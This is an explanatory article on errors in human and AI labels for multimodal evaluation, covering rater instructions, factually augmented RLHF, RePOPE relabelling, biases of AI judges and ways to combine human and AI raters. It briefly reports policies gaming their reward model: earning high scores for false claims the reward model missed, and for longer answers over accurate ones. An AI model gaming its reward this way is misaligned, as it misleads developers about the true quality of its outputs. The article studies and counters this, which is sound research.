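*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) presents 5,211 pairs of answers to prompts with images, for testing AI judges. For general tasks such as captioning, three expert raters answered three questions about each pair: whether the first answer was correct, whether the second was correct, and which was better, with the option of calling them roughly equal. The researchers dropped a pair if the experts gave three different verdicts or if most called the answers equal. Asking about correctness separately shows whether raters preferred an answer because they thought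 it was correct or as a matter of taste.

In early trials, raters sometimes objected to details that they couldn't determine from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers then told them to focus on major errors and omissions, and gave examples of each. Over several rounds of such changes, the share of correctness judgements on which all three raters agreed rose from 61% to 75%, and agreement on comparisons rose from 63% to 75%.

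If every question had one right answer and raters erred independently, the rise in unanimous agreement from 61% to 75% would imply that each rater's accuracy rose from about 85% to about 91%. But agreement could also have risen without anyone becoming more accurate, because the new instructions no longer required raters to report doubtful details. Telling raters to look for omissions may help them notice a missing boat, but telling them to ignore minor errors may lead them to overlook a wrong count. For captions, the instructions could state that a wrong number of objects is always a major error.

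Researchers can also ask raters to judge facts before style. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked raters which of two answers contained fewer hallucinations, meaning claims that the image or general knowledge didn't support. Raters chose the more helpful answer only if the two tied. The 10,000 comparisons cost 30 cents each, whereas the experts for Multimodal RewardBench were offered $250 an hour. This order stops a well-written false answer from winning on style, but only if raters recognise that it is false.

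### Facts for the reward model

Sun and colleagues also gave the reward model information about the image that the policy didn't have. In their first experiments, the reward model was too weak to detect many of the policy's false claims, so the policy could earn high scores for them. They then gave the reward model either five human-written captions of the image or explanations of the right answer, along with the image, the question and the policy's answer. They trained it on the same preference pairs as before, with this text added.

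For example, if the captions describe a parked motorcycle and the policy's answer mentions a rider, the reward model can detect the conflict even if it can't interpret the picture well. Two further rules lowered the reward for choosing a wrong option on a question with a known answer and for giving a long answer.

Ordinary RLHF left a small model's average score unchanged at 1.8 on a test of 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations, and the new method raised it to 2.1. The new method slightly lowered the model's score on POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't there, from 82.7 to 81.5. The researchers think ordinary RLHF did poorly because the policy earned reward by giving longer answers instead of more accurate ones. Since they added the extra text and the two penalties together, we can't tell how much the captions contributed.

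The method mainly addresses visual details that the reward model misses, but it could also reduce the effect of raters' misperceptions. If raters usually prefer answers that match the captions, the reward model can learn that matching them is good. It may then score "five" higher than "four" for a harbour whose captions mention five boats, even if most raters of that photograph chose "four". This fails if the people who wrote the captions also overlooked the fifth boat, or saw it but didn't mention it.

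Developers now have more direct ways to use known answers. Zhang and colleagues, for example, penalised a model for choosing trap answers about charts. Developers can also give an AI judge a correct answer for comparison, or train the judge on errors they have planted.

### Checking labels again

Some labels are easier to correct than to prevent. POPE asks models questions such as whether there is a chair in a photograph, and takes its answers from COCO's object labels, which cover 80 kinds of object. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people check the labels for all 500 photographs and agree on each answer:

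| Original label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", the object is there | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", it isn't | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels came from similar or related objects, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, or a kite carried over the shoulder as an umbrella. The wrong "no" labels came from barely visible objects that the original raters had missed, such as people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player and a thin strip of carrot in a salad. Many of these errors look like misperceptions. The ambiguous cases depended mostly on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

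The researchers corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and retested 17 models. They ranked the models by F1 score, which combines the share of real objects that a model reports with the share of its reports that are correct.

| Model | Share of "yes" answers | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54% | 1 | 10 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46% | 3 | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 44% | 12 | 2 |
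| PaliGemma2-3B | 41% | 14 | 4 |

The original labels marked some absent objects as present, so models that readily answer "yes" gained points and more cautious models lost points for correct answers. The top 12 models were within 1.4 points of each other, so a modest correction could change their order considerably. Training on labels with the same kind of error could also reward models for answering "yes" too readily.

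Wrong labels can have a similar effect outside vision. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected errors in a test of turning questions into database queries. The scores of 16 systems changed by −7% to +31% in relative terms, and their rankings changed too.

A second check reduces the errors that raters share only if the checkers notice more than the first raters did. Neuhaus and Hein's checkers looked for one named object at a time, which makes something like a thin strip of carrot easier to find. They could still have missed objects that the original raters also missed, so the true share of wrong "no" labels may be higher than 1.7%.

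### What AI judges overlook

Vision-language models can now do much of this rating and checking, but they also make perceptual mistakes. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a judge that misperceives an image from one that perceives it correctly but follows the text of the answer anyway.

The researchers took correct answers about images and changed a visual detail, such as a colour or a number, while keeping the reasoning plausible. They asked each judge to compare the two versions and, separately, to answer the question about the image itself. If a judge chose the false version and also answered the question wrong, the researchers counted this as a failure to see. If it chose the false version but answered the question correctly, they concluded that it had followed the text.

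| Judge | Correct choices | Failed to see | Saw correctly but followed the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Flex-Judge after new training | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

More than half of each judge's errors came from following the text. Better perception alone would therefore not correct these judges' errors, although some of their correct direct answers may have been lucky guesses. The two untrained judges did much better when the false answer also contained bad reasoning, so they were partly recognising poor arguments instead of checking the picture.

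The new training used about 3,000 examples with three answers each: a correct one, one with a visual error, and one with both a visual error and faulty reasoning. The closer the judge's ranking came to that order, the more reward it received. This needs no human preference labels because the researchers know which errors they added. They also checked the altered answers against the known answer to each question.

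The table may overstate the benefit for ordinary judging, because the test used the same kind of planted error as the training. On a broader test, training on ordinary preference pairs raised the correlation between Flex-Judge's scores and people's scores from 0.404 to 0.454, and a version of the new training with more examples raised it to 0.476. The planted errors therefore added little to general agreement with people, though they may matter more for answers whose only fault is a visual detail.

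Much larger judges miss planted errors too. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 on over 4,000 examples with 40 kinds of change. Some examples were written answers about images, and others were generated images that should match a prompt. People checked that each planted error was real but not absurdly obvious. The table shows the range of errors missed across the four judges and several sets of instructions:

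| Judge's task | Errors missed in text about images | Errors missed in generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Score one output | 25–48% | 32–56% |
| Score one output, given a correct reference | 15–22% | 22–30% |
| Choose between the correct and the faulty output | 12–23% | 18–36% |

The rows aren't fully comparable because each task needed its own definition of a missed error. When outputs were scored one at a time, an error counted as missed if it didn't change the score. When outputs were scored against a reference, an error counted as missed if the faulty output still got full marks. Still, comparing two outputs seems to make a planted error easier to find. A correct reference also helps, though developers often won't have one.

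Comparisons make judges oversensitive to harmless differences. When two outputs differed only by a harmless change, such as a paraphrase, the judges rated them equally good in only 11% to 35% of cases. False preferences add noise to the labels, and if they consistently favour one kind of wording, the learned reward could favour it too.

Longer reasoning helped the judges score single answers about images but generally made their comparisons worse. In their explanations, the judges also sometimes described an error in an answer without lowering its score, a failure similar to one Park and colleagues found in smaller models. Newer models may miss fewer errors.

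### Typical-looking images

An automatic judge can also prefer an image because it looks typical. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026), one prompt calls for an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. People and automatic judges chose the better match for 900 such pairs. The correct choice was the less typical image every time:

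| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of human raters | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| ImageReward, trained on human preferences | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| PickScore, trained on human preferences | 32% | 34% | 31% |

PickScore did worse than chance, so it tended to score the typical image higher even when a detail was wrong. This may be because the people whose choices trained it liked pictures of cats more than pictures of cockroaches, not because they miscounted branches. When Roy and colleagues asked people specifically which image matched the prompt, most chose correctly. A reward model trained on general preferences can therefore measure factual accuracy poorly even if its raters saw every image accurately.

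The researchers also trained a judge on separate pairs from the same collection, and it chose correctly in 91% to 98% of cases. They present this as a first attempt at this particular problem, because a judge trained to resist typical images may still miss other errors.

### Combining people and AI

Adding an AI judge to human raters helps only if it is right on some of the inputs that they get wrong. Suppose a rater and an AI judge each choose the correct caption 80% of the time. How much they reveal about each other's mistakes depends on how often they are wrong together:

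| Both wrong | They agree | Correct when they agree | Rater's errors exposed by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent errors) | 68% | 94% | 80% |
| 12% | 84% | 86% | 40% |
| 20% (the same errors) | 100% | 80% | 0% |

Kang and colleagues' picture questions and the tests with misleading charts both suggest that people and models share some errors but not others.

In Roy and colleagues' study, GPT-5 chose wrongly on 44% to 49% of all pairs, depending on the category. If we treat every answer as a choice between the two images, we can roughly estimate from its published agreement with people that it was wrong on about 70% to 80% of the pairs that most people got wrong. It would have exposed only 20% to 30% of these errors while also disagreeing with many of people's correct choices, so letting it overrule people would have made these labels worse.

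When an AI judge and human raters disagree about a pair, it is more useful to re-examine the pair than to count the AI's judgment as a vote. Developers could send the pair to someone with more time or a sharper copy of the image. For example, if the AI judge counts five boats in a photograph and the raters count four, a sharper copy can settle which caption is right. Developers could also check a random sample of the pairs on which the AI and the raters agree, since both may have made the same mistake. It is best to avoid a judge trained on the same raters' labels, because it may have learned their mistakes.
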